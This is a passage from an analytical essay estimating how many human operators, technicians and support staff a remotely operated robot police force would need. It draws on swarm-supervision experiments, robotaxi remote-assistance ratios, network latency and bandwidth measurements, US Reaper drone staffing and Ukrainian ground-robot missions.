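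Another DARPA programme, OFFSET, put one person in charge of about 100 machines. In November 2021, at the US Army's Fort Campbell, two commanders took turns sending a swarm of small drones and ground robots into a mock town. On the main test days the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), written by members of the team that built the system, concludes that one person can.

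The commander could control many vehicles by giving orders to groups. A prepared plan sent batches of vehicles to survey buildings, software could choose which vehicles to send, and vehicles that blocked one another tried to find another route on their own. Group orders can greatly increase fan-out, the number of robots one operator can run, because they take less of the operator's time per robot. If an order takes 60 seconds to give and 20 robots can carry it out, the commander spends only 3 seconds per robot.

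Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, using heart rate, breathing, speech and other measurements. It exceeded their threshold for overload in 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3 percent. But on the day important visitors came and the team planned to launch every real vehicle at once, it exceeded the threshold in 16 percent of estimates during the first 35 minutes. The commander was trying to free blocked drones, find out which vehicles were still working and send out more. After the visitors had left, the commander's estimated workload stayed above the threshold for more than three and a half minutes. Stress may have inflated the estimates, because it also affects heart rate and breathing, but the commander did have much more to do.

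Both commanders found it especially hard to pick out individual vehicles. One said that when they couldn't rely on the software to allocate vehicles, they were "stuck in the mud" and couldn't attend to anything at a higher level.

That is a serious limitation for police work. In the exercise, enemies and civilians were printed tags that the robots' cameras could easily recognise, and a robot dealt with an enemy by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with it. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and other people changed the batteries and watched for accidents. In a real square, robots would meet people who move about, resemble one another and change their minds. The operator could give one order to 100 robots only if it was acceptable to treat everyone there much the same. One person could far more easily have the robots gas the whole square than have them find ten ringleaders in it.

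### One adviser for 43 cars

Each robotaxi operator covers many more machines than operators did in most of these experiments. In February 2026, Waymo had about one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, and its 3,000 cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes of work a week, so they can spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes per ride.

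They probably spend much less, but Waymo hasn't said how much. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The ratio therefore shows how many assistants are on duty but not how busy they are or how many more cars they could handle.

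A few people can serve many cars because they only give advice. While an assistant works out how to handle a confusing arrangement of traffic cones, the car keeps steering, braking and detecting pedestrians, so a connection delay of a fraction of a second matters much less than it would to someone driving the car remotely.

If people had to drive the cars remotely, 3,000 cars on the road would need 3,000 drivers. One operator can therefore run just one of these cars or more than 40, depending on what the operator has to do for them.

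Police robots would have trouble copying this arrangement. Traffic has rules, other drivers mostly want to avoid a collision, and a car can usually slow down or stop when its software can't resolve a situation. The people in front of a police robot may be trying to defeat it. Deciding whether to use tear gas on a group that includes children also ought to take longer than the few seconds needed to choose a lane. If a person must approve each use of force, the number of approvals sets a minimum number of operators, however well the robots move by themselves.

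### When every robot needs help at once

The 1:43 ratio is also an average over cars that mostly get into difficulty at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote assistants at once. An assistant could easily have handled any one of these requests on a normal day, but they came in faster than the staff could answer them, and a backlog formed.

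The earlier example of a ruler who replaces 500 riot police with 500 robots and 20 supervisors shows why this happens. Suppose that on a normal day each robot needs one minute of help per hour. About eight robots need help at any given moment. As long as their problems are unrelated, the number almost never exceeds 20, so robots hardly ever wait. The supervisors are busy less than half the time, so cutting a few might look like a sensible way to save money.

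Then protests start in every large city at noon, and all 500 robots request help within the same minute. Twenty supervisors can answer 20 one-minute requests a minute, so the last robot waits 24 minutes. By then the first robots will have needed help again. If the crowds are as hostile as in the earlier example, with activity and interaction times of 20 seconds each, each supervisor can keep one robot working and the other 480 stand idle. To keep them all working, the ruler would need 500 supervisors on duty, as many people as the riot police the robots replaced.

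About 12 of the 20 supervisors are free at an average moment, so a hostile protest in a single square with more than a dozen robots would occupy every free supervisor in the country.

A small control room staff can cope only if the robots' problems are spread out in time, and protests tend to bunch them together. News of a stolen election or a police killing reaches every city at about the same time. Organisers often have everyone come out at the same hour, partly so that the police can't deal with one town after another. Protesters who understood the system could also deliberately add to the operators' workload by surrounding robots that would otherwise have needed no attention.

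Simultaneous protests stretch an ordinary police force as well, but an officer who can't reach headquarters can still decide for himself whether to advance or back off. A robot waiting for its supervisor can't make that decision unless the ruler has given its software that power.

Supervisors may also perform worse when the number of robots on their screens jumps. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones, between 4 and 24 at a time. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to say what colour it had been. Small changes in the number of drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but increases of eight or more lowered it. Some participants said that big increases made them panic. The researchers acknowledge that software could do most of this kind of monitoring,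 so the experiment is better evidence of the shock of a sudden increase than of how well a trained operator would handle one.

### Better software, reserve operators and safe stops

A government that expected such a surge could prepare for it, most cheaply by making robots send fewer requests. Once engineers have seen a blackout, they can program cars to cross junctions with dead traffic lights without requesting help. They could also program police robots to hold a line or follow a crowd at a distance, and to send a request only when somebody attacks them. This works best for problems engineers have already seen, and protesters would keep looking for new ones.

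Software can also decide which robot an operator should help first. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which of four robots people chose to help, and trained software to imitate those choices. Twelve people then each managed twelve robots in a video-game maze. They did significantly better when the software chose which robot to help than when they chose themselves. In an earlier trial, users tended to find it confusing when the software only highlighted a robot, and preferred to have it switch them to that robot automatically.

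This helps with the problem Crandall and Cummings saw, that people with many robots choose badly among them, but an operator can still control only one robot at a time. The eleven robots that the software didn't select kept running on their own imperfect programming. In a game, the resulting mistakes only lose points. With armed robots, some people would be facing a machine that nobody was watching, and whoever trained the software would have helped decide which people.

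Reserve operators would do more to shorten the queue. Riot police have to travel by bus from one city to another, but a reserve operator can take over a robot in any city as soon as the connection works. The ruler therefore needs only one national reserve rather than a separate one for each city.

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, suggests that some slack is useful. In their experiment, 16 people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, directing simulated robots that searched for bombs. In the simpler version, each member of a pair kept an average of 2.19 robots active, compared with 3.47 for people working alone. In the harder version, which had 14 robots, members of pairs also answered 42 percent more questions from a "commander" and felt less time pressure. They had attention to spare, which a control room needs before a surge. But they found no more bombs per person than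 people working alone, so a ruler would need extra staff to get that spare attention.

Extra operators also have to coordinate. Porat and colleagues compared three people sharing three drones with one person who had three drones and extra software tools. The team missed only 1 percent of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, and the single operator missed 3 percent. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases, against 8 percent for the single operator. The team also needed 13 minutes to get the mission running steadily, which is a long time in a riot, while the single operator needed three and a half. Clear roles would probably help. In the experiment by Whetten and colleagues, pairs in which one person concentrated on the mine-clearing robots tended to find more mines.

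The larger difficulty with reserves is political. Suppose the ruler keeps 20 supervisors on duty and has another 480 people who normally do other work but can take over robots during a revolt. When a revolt comes, the ruler depends on all 500 people, and any of them can refuse.

The ruler could instead accept that many robots will have to wait for an operator, and make sure they wait safely. A heavy police robot that stops in the middle of a narrow bridge, unlike a robotaxi that stops in the road, may still be doing what the police want. Its activity time is hours, because it can keep blocking the bridge without a new command, so a few operators could close many bridges. But robots meant to break up a crowd are useless once they stop, and protesters would soon learn what makes them stop. Even the robots on bridges would need an operator's help when people started climbing over them or covering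 their cameras.

A worse option for a ruler in a hurry is to let the robots proceed unless an operator objects in time. This would eliminate the queue, because in a surge most requests would expire before anyone read them. Each of the 20 supervisors would still nominally be in charge of 25 armed robots, but no human would have considered most of the decisions to use force.

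## What do signal delay and limited bandwidth rule out?

Signal delay rules out most work that requires an operator to react to another person's movements as they happen, such as wrestling a suspect into handcuffs. It matters much less for watching a street, blocking a bridge or gassing a crowd. Limited bandwidth slows robots down and limits what their operators can see, but a modern city's mobile network could probably carry video from a thousand robots, as long as they didn't all gather in one place.

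### Adding up the delay

Suppose a man swings a stick at a police robot. The robot's camera has to capture the swing, and its computer has to compress the video and send it. The operator's computer then decompresses and displays it, the operator reacts, the command travels back, and the robot's motors move. Each step adds delay, which engineers call latency. The table adds up these delays, in milliseconds, for good equipment on three kinds of control link.

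| Part of the loop | 5G | Starlink (low orbit) | High-orbit satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, copying and display | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Compressing the video | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Decompressing it | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Network, robot to operator | 22 | 43 | 239 |
| Operator's reaction | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Network, operator to robot | 15 | 36 | 239 |
| Robot copies the operator's movement | 54 | 54 | 54 |
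| Total | 379 | 421 | 820 |

The video times come from *TeleMultiStream* (2026), in which Lv, Hu and colleagues sent video from three cameras to an operator's headset over a wired network. The 5G and Starlink times are medians that Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen measured in central Copenhagen for *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025). The reaction time and the robot's own delay come from *ExtremControl* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot built to respond quickly. The high-orbit figure follows from distance and the speed of light. These satellites are about 35,800 kilometres up, so a signal needs at least 239 milliseconds to reach one and come back down, and real links take longer.

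On 5G, the network accounts for only 37 of the 379 milliseconds. Distance within a country adds little. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* describes a test between hospitals 150 kilometres apart. The network's round trip took 4 milliseconds on a reserved line, while the video took 92 milliseconds to get from camera to screen. So a ruler could put all his operators in one guarded building in the capital with almost no loss of speed.

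Many real machines are much slower than the one in the table. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues drove an electric car remotely over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg (*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, 2025). The video took 202 milliseconds on average to get from camera to screen, give or take about 50, and a command's round trip took 47 milliseconds. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports a video delay of 150 to 160 milliseconds on another system, and 5G would add about 20.

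The Luxembourg car's steering was the slowest part. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, put magnets and sensors on the operator's steering wheel and the car's, and timed how long the second took to follow the first. The median delay was between 768 and 931 milliseconds, depending on the test. Most of it came from the steering motor and its control software, so a better motor would have helped this car far more than a better phone network. Adding the video delay brings the total to about a second, not counting the operator's reaction time.

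Satellite links also have interruptions that don't show up in a median. In central Copenhagen, Starlink took more than half a second to carry data from the vehicle, or failed to carry it at all, 17 percent of the time. OneWeb, a rival network with fewer satellites, did so 21 percent of the time. Both 5G networks stayed under half a second more than 99.99 percent of the time. The satellite links tended to drop at street corners, where a turn put buildings between the antenna and the satellites. During one turn, OneWeb lost its connection for more than 20 seconds and Starlink repeatedly cut out for about a second. A robot could therefore lose its link while following a suspect around a corner.

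Starlink's connection is unsteady even under open sky. *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) describes a 15-second cycle in which switches between satellites cause spikes in delay. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* reports a pause of a few seconds every five minutes in a remote surgery experiment, possibly also caused by switches between satellites.

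### Overshooting, then stopping to wait

Signal delay makes operators overshoot. Suppose an operator is turning a robot to face someone, the robot turns at 60 degrees a second, and the video and commands together take half a second to arrive. If the operator lets go of the control when the screen shows the robot facing the person, the robot stops 30 degrees too far. The operator then turns it back and overshoots again.

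People learn to avoid this by making a small movement, stopping, and waiting for the picture to catch up. *HuMiT* (2026) compared ways of controlling a humanoid robot and found that two slower systems stayed stable while walking and handling objects, but their operators had to pause and correct after each motion.

The pauses on a slow link also reduce the number of robots one person can run, so the ruler needs more operators. The operator in the earlier example needed 60 seconds to deal with each patrol robot and could run ten of them. If each visit involves 20 small movements and the operator waits a second after each, the visit takes 80 seconds and the operator can run only seven robots.

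### Where the 300-millisecond limit comes from

The best-known limit on delay in remote driving comes from a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. They compared driving with no added delay, 150 milliseconds and 300 milliseconds, in situations including parking, a double curve and a course marked out with pylons. According to a summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 150 milliseconds made no significant difference. A 300-millisecond delay made driving clearly worse, especially on the pylon course, but was often tolerable at low speed or in simple situations.

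People have since used the 300-millisecond figure in opposite ways. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the study as a sign that a delay of that length can make remote driving dangerous. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) treats it as the longest delay a driver could tolerate, and subtracts 50 milliseconds for sensors and motors to get a limit of 250 milliseconds. Both readings are defensible, because how much delay a driver can tolerate depends on the speed and the task.

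An experiment by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues suggests that remote driving does not suddenly become unworkable when the delay passes 300 milliseconds. Their simulator already took 413 milliseconds to show the effect of a turn of the wheel. They added another 100 or 300 milliseconds and lowered the video quality while 25 people drove past hazards such as pedestrians and a rolling box. People could still drive, at roughly 20 kilometres an hour. The longer delay raised their heart rates and made them reverse the steering wheel slightly more often, as one would expect if they were overshooting. The estimated crash rate more than doubled, but there were so few crashes that this could easily be chance.

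In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while people drove a mobile robot. The signals first changed noticeably at delays of 100 to 200 milliseconds and levelled off above 400, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the drivers had no attention left. If they are right, an operator whose link is delayed by more than 400 milliseconds has no attention to spare even before something goes wrong in the street.

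The faster a robot moves, the farther it travels during these delays. The Luxembourg researchers judged their car safe only below 20 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it travels 1.1 metres in the time the video takes to arrive. A police robot could patrol at that speed, but it couldn't chase a car.

### Why robotaxis tolerate more

Robotaxi companies accept similar or longer delays because their remote staff mainly give advice. The average one-way latencies they gave Senator Markey in 2026 were mostly between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 for its US centres and 250 for its overseas ones, which hold half its remote staff. May Mobility averaged 100 to 140 but gave 500 as its worst case, and Zoox gave a worst case of 333. Nuro reported 200. Motional's data took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the assistant and 80 to go back, presumably because video is bulkier than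 advice. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, although Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely.

If the delay is the same in both directions, the round trip means an overseas Waymo assistant's answer arrives at least half a second after the car sends its request, plus the assistant's thinking time. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe limit for this kind of work, so each company has in effect chosen its own. Several of the companies design their cars to stop safely, typically at the roadside, if the cars can't reach an assistant in time.

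Police robots could get the same benefit if they steered themselves and asked people only for decisions. A ruler could then hire operators abroad, with a signal delay of perhaps a tenth of a second each way. But an old picture can lead to a bad decision. If an operator approves a shot at a man holding a gun, the man may have dropped it by the time the robot fires.

### Robots that have to touch things

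The clearest evidence on how delay affects handling objects comes from the *ExtremControl* experiments, in which operators controlled a humanoid robot with their own body movements. The researchers added delay and ran each task ten times.

| Total delay | Ping-pong balls returned | Time balancing a ball on a paddle | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
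| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

With a signal delay of 200 milliseconds, the robot took a third longer to stack cubes and missed most of the moving balls. Delay would probably therefore be a bigger problem when grabbing a man who is pulling his arm away than when opening a drawer, which stays still.

These tests measure only the delay between the operator's movement and the robot's. Ten earlier humanoid systems that the researchers timed from published videos took between 178 and more than 700 milliseconds. Newer systems are faster, and *Teleopit* (2026) reports responses within about 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. But the operator still needs about 200 milliseconds to react, and longer to judge whether someone is reaching for a phone or a knife. The *ExtremControl* system also assumes limited contact with its surroundings, which would be unlikely in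 a struggle.

Delay is easier to tolerate in remote surgery than in a remote arrest, because a surgical patient is unconscious and the surgeon can pause, whereas a person resisting arrest will use the pause to get away. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a private line with a delay of about 150 milliseconds. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* also cites laboratory studies in which 250 or even 300 milliseconds was workable, although Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, question whether current claims are too optimistic.

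### Video for one robot and for a thousand

Video needs far more bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, than commands do. Neumeier puts the minimum for a remotely driven vehicle at 3 megabits per second for three low-resolution cameras and 0.25 for steering commands. Without compression, those cameras would need about 660 megabits per second at 30 frames a second. Compression avoids most of this by sending mainly what has changed since the last frame, so a moving crowd in drifting smoke takes more data to send clearly than an empty street.

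Limited bandwidth slows Ukraine's ground robots. Pultarova reports in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* that some of their Starlink terminals get as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes the video poor. The entrepreneur Andriy Dovbenko told Pultarova that this limits the robots to about 10 kilometres an hour, so they need up to two hours to cross the 20-kilometre zone where Russian drones target them. Dovbenko wants them to drive at least twice as fast.

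An operator with too little bandwidth has to choose between sharper pictures and more of them. At 10 frames a second, a robot driving at 20 kilometres an hour moves 56 centimetres between pictures, far enough to put a wheel in a hole that the last picture didn't show. At 30 frames a second, it moves 19 centimetres, but each picture gets a third as much data.

Ten megabits per second is too little, even though Neumeier's minimum is 3, because low-resolution video is good enough for a road but not for spotting a ditch in a muddy field. Lv and colleagues set aside 16 megabits per second for their three cameras even at the lower of two resolutions. Satellite links also fluctuate. Vibration, rain and tree cover disrupt the Ukrainian terminals, and so many of them share the network near the front that each gets less bandwidth. In central Copenhagen, Starlink usually sent nearly 5 megabits per second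 from the vehicle, but 0.1 or less in the worst tenth of measurements.

A ruler with 1,000 robots in one city would probably use the city's mobile network instead. Central Copenhagen has about 15 base stations per square kilometre. The table is for a city with that density throughout, where the robots can use every station. The middle column is for robots spread over 100 square kilometres, and the last is for robots all within one square kilometre.

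| Video from each robot | Whole city | Per station, robots spread out | Per station, robots together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Mbit/s (Neumeier's minimum) | 3 Gbit/s | 2 Mbit/s | 200 Mbit/s |
| 16 Mbit/s (three better cameras) | 16 Gbit/s | 11 Mbit/s | 1,067 Mbit/s |
| 46 Mbit/s (three sharp cameras) | 46 Gbit/s | 31 Mbit/s | 3,067 Mbit/s |

If a base station can receive a combined 200 megabits per second from all the devices in range, which is plausible for 5G, it can carry the robots' video while they are spread out. Once the robots gather in one place, even the lowest-quality video uses all of the station's capacity, and the protesters' phones are uploading video too.

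Robots don't all need to send video constantly. If 40 operators run the 1,000 robots and each watches one at a time, the network has to carry only 40 good streams, or 43 megabits per second for each station even in the crowded case. The robots nobody is watching can send an occasional still picture or an alert. This reduction disappears in a hostile crowd, where each robot may need its own operator and video stream. The network is therefore likely to run out of capacity just when the ruler runs out of operators.

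Governments often shut down mobile internet during protests. If the network could disconnect the public but keep the robots connected, a shutdown would free up capacity for the robots. A shutdown that could not separate the two would disconnect the robots as well. The company that runs the network could also disconnect them on purpose.

### Blind spots, lost links and jamming

Even a good video link doesn't show an operator what a person on the spot would see. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that he once spent nearly 40 minutes driving a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. The robot had four cameras, but none clearly showed what its tracks were about to hit. Every few metres he stopped, switched between cameras and tried to work out the shape of the ground, while his team waited in the open.

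Rivero's team could get a better view only by raising a camera on a mast above their armoured vehicle. A small drone overhead can also give a police robot's operator a better view, but somebody has to fly it and change its batteries. Two cameras side by side let the operator perceive depth, but more video has to be sent.

Losing line of sight was the most common reason Rivero's missions failed. Buildings and ditches blocked the radio signal, and the team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. Police in a city would meet the same problem in stairwells and underground stations.

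*Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) treats a lost link as a very long delay. If a robot takes six minutes to get through a tunnel without a signal, the operator in effect faces a six-minute delay. The operator could attend to other robots in the meantime, provided the robot can be trusted on its own. Otherwise, robots can relay signals for one another, with one staying near the entrance while others go in. If one gets stuck out of range, another can drive back towards it until they regain contact. Either way, the ruler has to buy robots that spend part of their time relaying signals.

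Ukrainian engineers have built tethered drones that hover about 150 metres up and relay radio signals. One of the developers, Burukin, told Pultarova that the drones extend the range between ground units from a couple of kilometres to more than 40. But if someone shoots down a relay drone, every robot that depends on it loses contact at once.

An enemy can also jam a radio link by drowning it out with noise. Rivero writes that Ukrainian operators struggle with Russian jamming and with interference from their own side, and switch between satellite, direct radio, relays and fibre-optic cable depending on conditions. RAND points out that no one can jam a cable. But the cable's length limits how far the robot can go, and a blast or rough ground can sever it. In a city, traffic would run over the cable and protesters could cut it with scissors.

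A simpler safeguard is to give the robot two kinds of link. In central Copenhagen, using Starlink and OneWeb together would have cut the time without a usable connection to about 2 percent. But the vehicle would need two antennas, and the OneWeb antenna alone was 90 centimetres square. Pairing a satellite link with a mobile-network link would suit most police robots better, because the two seldom fail for the same reason.

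### Which jobs tolerate a second of delay

A one-second signal delay does little harm to surveillance or loudspeaker warnings. A picture of someone breaking a curfew is just as incriminating a second later. A robot blocking a bridge or a gate can work with a much longer delay.

An operator can also disperse a crowd using delayed video, provided they don't care exactly whom the gas reaches, because a crowd of thousands doesn't move far in a second. But someone running at 4 metres a second will be 4 metres from where a one-second-old picture shows them. To hit that person with a rubber bullet, the robot needs software that tracks the target while the operator only authorises the shot. Without that software, delay makes weapons that affect everyone in an area more practical than aimed ones.

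Operators can kill people who stay in one place even with much longer delays. A robot carrying explosives can creep up to a building, as Ukrainian robots did at the school in Kupiansk, even if its operator sees the door a second late. A remotely operated gun can also guard a fence with that delay, but its operator may shoot somebody who turned back or raised their hands during that second.

With a one-second signal delay, an operator can drive a vehicle remotely only at about walking pace. A robot can't pursue someone on foot with that delay unless it steers itself. Landing a large aircraft is even harder, which is one reason air forces have used local crews for take-off and landing while distant pilots fly the rest of the mission by satellite.

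Signal delay slows a house search but doesn't rule it out, because cupboards and drawers stay put while the operator waits for the picture. The search becomes much more dangerous if someone with a knife is hiding in the house.

A remotely operated robot can't arrest a person who resists if the signal is delayed by a second, and may not be able to if it is delayed by a fifth of a second. The operator has to see or feel an arm twist and respond before it gets free, without breaking it. Moving the operators to a van round the corner would hardly help, since on 5G it would cut the 379-millisecond delay by at most 37 milliseconds. The robot would have to control its own grip, and until it can do that safely, the ruler still needs police officers to make the arrest.

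## How many people does a remotely operated force need in all?

A remotely operated force needs many more people than its operators. The US Air Force has needed between 108 and 340 people, depending on who is counted, to keep one drone over a region around the clock. Only 26 of them fly the drone or point its cameras. Robots could still let a ruler use thousands fewer enforcers in a large city, but only if each operator runs several robots. Once each operator can run a few dozen, assigning them more robots would reduce the number of operators only slightly, and most of the remaining people are technicians and arrest teams.

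### One drone in the air around the clock

The best-documented remote force is the US fleet of Reapers, armed drones that a pilot and a sensor operator usually control from a base in the United States. The Air Force measures the fleet in combat lines. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, defines a combat line as the ability to keep a drone over a region almost continuously, including the time it spends flying there and back.

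CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021) puts the staff of a typical combat line at 108 people for four aircraft. Of these, 49 work at mission control in the United States and 59 at an airfield nearer the target. The 108 include 13 pilots and 13 sensor operators, and more than half are maintainers.

Ten of those pilots share a single seat at mission control. A week has 168 hours, so each flies about 17 hours a week on average. The Air Force limits how long crews can fly and makes them rest between shifts, and they need time for training and leave. Even ten may be too few. GAO found in 2014 that the Air Force had set its crew numbers too low by leaving out some of the work that units do. In September 2019, 20 percent of the Air Force's drone pilot posts and 28 percent of its sensor operator posts were empty.

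Other counts are higher because they include more people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people per patrol, and the U.S. Air Force's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* gives nearly 200. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) counts 1,020 military personnel for a squadron of 12 Reapers, or 340 for every four aircraft. Of those 340, about 127 belong to the squadron itself, 83 belong to units that support it, and 130 are its share of the military's administrative staff. A ruler would need administrators for police on foot too, so the fairest count of the people a patrol adds is probably 210, the squadron and support units alone.

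Some of the extra people are analysts who watch the live video. Clausen, who wrote a series of articles on these patrols for the Air Force, says they can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. The Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, needed about 260 people per patrol, about 160 of them imagery analysts. CSIS leaves analysts out of its comparison between drones and crewed aircraft, because the same video from a crewed plane would need just as many. That makes sense for aircraft, but a police officer interprets the scene while standing in it, so if a robot replaces the officer, somebody else has to watch its video.

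### Why drones needed a second crew at the runway

For years, drones flown by a crew in the United States needed a second crew at the overseas airfield for takeoff and landing. As Clausen describes it, the local crew started the engine and took off using a direct radio link. Once the drone had climbed high enough, they switched it to a satellite link and handed it over to the American base. After the mission, the crew in the United States flew it back and the local crew landed it.

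The reason was signal delay, which CSIS puts at about 540 milliseconds for the round trip through a high-orbit satellite. If a gust tips a drone's wing just before it touches down at 50 metres a second, the drone travels 27 metres before a correction can reach it, even with an instant reaction from the pilot and no delay in the cable between the base and the satellite station. A pilot has room to recover from overcorrecting high in the air, but not just above a runway. A direct radio link has almost no delay, but it works only within line of sight, so somebody has to sit near the runway.

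This arrangement took three extra pilots and three extra sensor operators per combat line. In July 2021 the U.S. Air Force showed that it could do without them. A crew at one base in Nevada used a satellite link and an automatic take-off and landing system to launch a Reaper from another base about 90 kilometres away. Crews now train to do this, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that people must still supervise the autopilot for safety.

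Automatic landing could remove six of the 108 people. The other 53 at the airfield would stay, because somebody there has to refuel, arm and repair the aircraft. A ruler's police robots would also need mechanics wherever they were stationed, even if all their drivers worked in the capital.

### More flying with the same people

Reapers did save labour per flight hour. CSIS found that a drone needs about as many people as a typical crewed military aircraft but flies much more. At its peak, the average Reaper flew nearly 1,500 hours a year, compared with 400 to 800 for most crewed surveillance planes. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, helped pay for the study, so one might expect the study to emphasise the savings.

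But it also found that the total number of people did not fall. Commanders wanted far more surveillance than they had been getting, and used every extra hour. The number of combat lines rose from 33 in 2008 to 60 in 2015. By 2017 Reapers and their predecessors, the Predators, were flying about six times as many hours as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined. The old U-2 spy planes kept flying as much as before.

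If a ruler likewise used robots to watch more streets, his force would not shrink, even though he had gained a lot of control.

### Who works on one robot mission in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots are much cheaper and simpler than Reapers, but RAND judges that they "do not drastically reduce overall personnel requirements", because people still operate them remotely. RAND's commentary gives no personnel count to support this, but descriptions of individual missions make it believable.

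Washington Monthly (2026) followed a night attack by three small explosive robots from the 3rd Assault Brigade. A commander, three operators and a navigator worked on it for more than five hours. Someone also flew a drone overhead after sunrise, and technicians maintained the unit's robots at a hub. Near the Russian bunker, one enemy drone blew up two of the robots, and the blast destroyed the third. The unit says that 75 percent of its robots reach their targets and complete their missions.

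So five people ran three robots, not counting the drone pilot or the technicians. One of the operators was a double amputee, so remote work can use people who can't serve in the infantry. That matters to an army short of recruits, even if it doesn't reduce the number of jobs.

Supply runs also take several people. CEPA, an American think tank, describes one by the 92nd Assault Brigade near Kharkiv. One man drove the robot towards the front in a van. A second then steered the robot and a third navigated, while their company commander oversaw the operation. Soldiers at the front unloaded the supplies. On the way back, the team used a second robot to recover one that had broken down on an earlier trip. The commander said that ground robots take far more time to operate than small explosive drones, and that the unit needs about a week to adapt each new one for the front.

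The robots also need people to repair them. The Modern War Institute article by Jorge Rivero, the retired Marine, describes workshops of ten to twelve people inside the Ukrainian brigades' drone battalions, who make spare parts, fix robots within hours and change radio frequencies when the Russians find a new way to jam them. He also describes a Lithuanian repair vehicle that carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment. Operators do some repairs themselves, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s robot army is exploding in size* (2026) lists repair kits among their equipment. The number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 67 to 167 in four months, so the army has had to find operators and technicians for 100 more units.

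### Ten thousand loads are not ten thousand soldiers

Some Ukrainian figures overstate how many soldiers robots replace. The Lowy Institute reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots carried more than 200 tonnes of goods in a month, "the equivalent of 10,000 soldiers each carrying 20 kilograms". The 10,000 is the number of 20-kilogram loads in 200 tonnes. About 333 soldiers, each carrying one load a night for 30 nights, could have moved the same weight.

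By our rough estimate, the robots needed 108 people. According to Rivero, one of the brigade's robots can deliver at most 450 pounds (about 204 kilograms) per mission, so 200 tonnes would take at least 980 missions. The Lowy Institute mentions a robot that made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours per trip. If each trip occupies a commander, a van driver, an operator and a navigator for that long, 980 trips take about 19,000 hours of work. At 200 hours a month each, that is 96 people, to which we add a workshop of 12.

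On these assumptions, the robots and 108 people did the work of 333 porters, saving about two thirds of the labour. If the robots usually travelled half full, they would have needed about 200 people, and the saving would have been about 40 percent. The true saving could be larger, because few soldiers could carry 20 kilograms for many kilometres under drones every night for a month, and many of those who tried would die.

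One Ukrainian assault unit says that 164 robot missions did work that would have taken about 2,300 soldiers, or 14 per mission. Fourteen people with 20 kilograms each carry 280 kilograms, which is not far from a robot's load, so the unit probably counted how many soldiers it would take to carry each load. If so, a soldier who made ten trips would count as ten soldiers.

### Lives saved and staff saved

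Ukraine's General Staff says that robots have reduced casualties by up to 30 percent, according to Rivero. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, expects that units that use ground robots well could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. His 30 percent refers to how many soldiers the army has to send forward, not to casualties.

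Robots that save lives can reduce the number of recruits an army needs without reducing its number of posts. Suppose a unit with 1,000 posts at the front loses 100 people a month, and robots cut this to 70. The unit still has 1,000 posts to fill, but it needs 360 fewer replacements over a year. CEPA reports a case in which a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle sent to fetch one wounded soldier, and six more soldiers were injured in later attempts. A robot could have spared all seven, though the army would still have had the same number of posts. Saving lives is an excellent reason for Ukraine to buy robots, but a ruler whose police rarely die on duty would gain very little this way.

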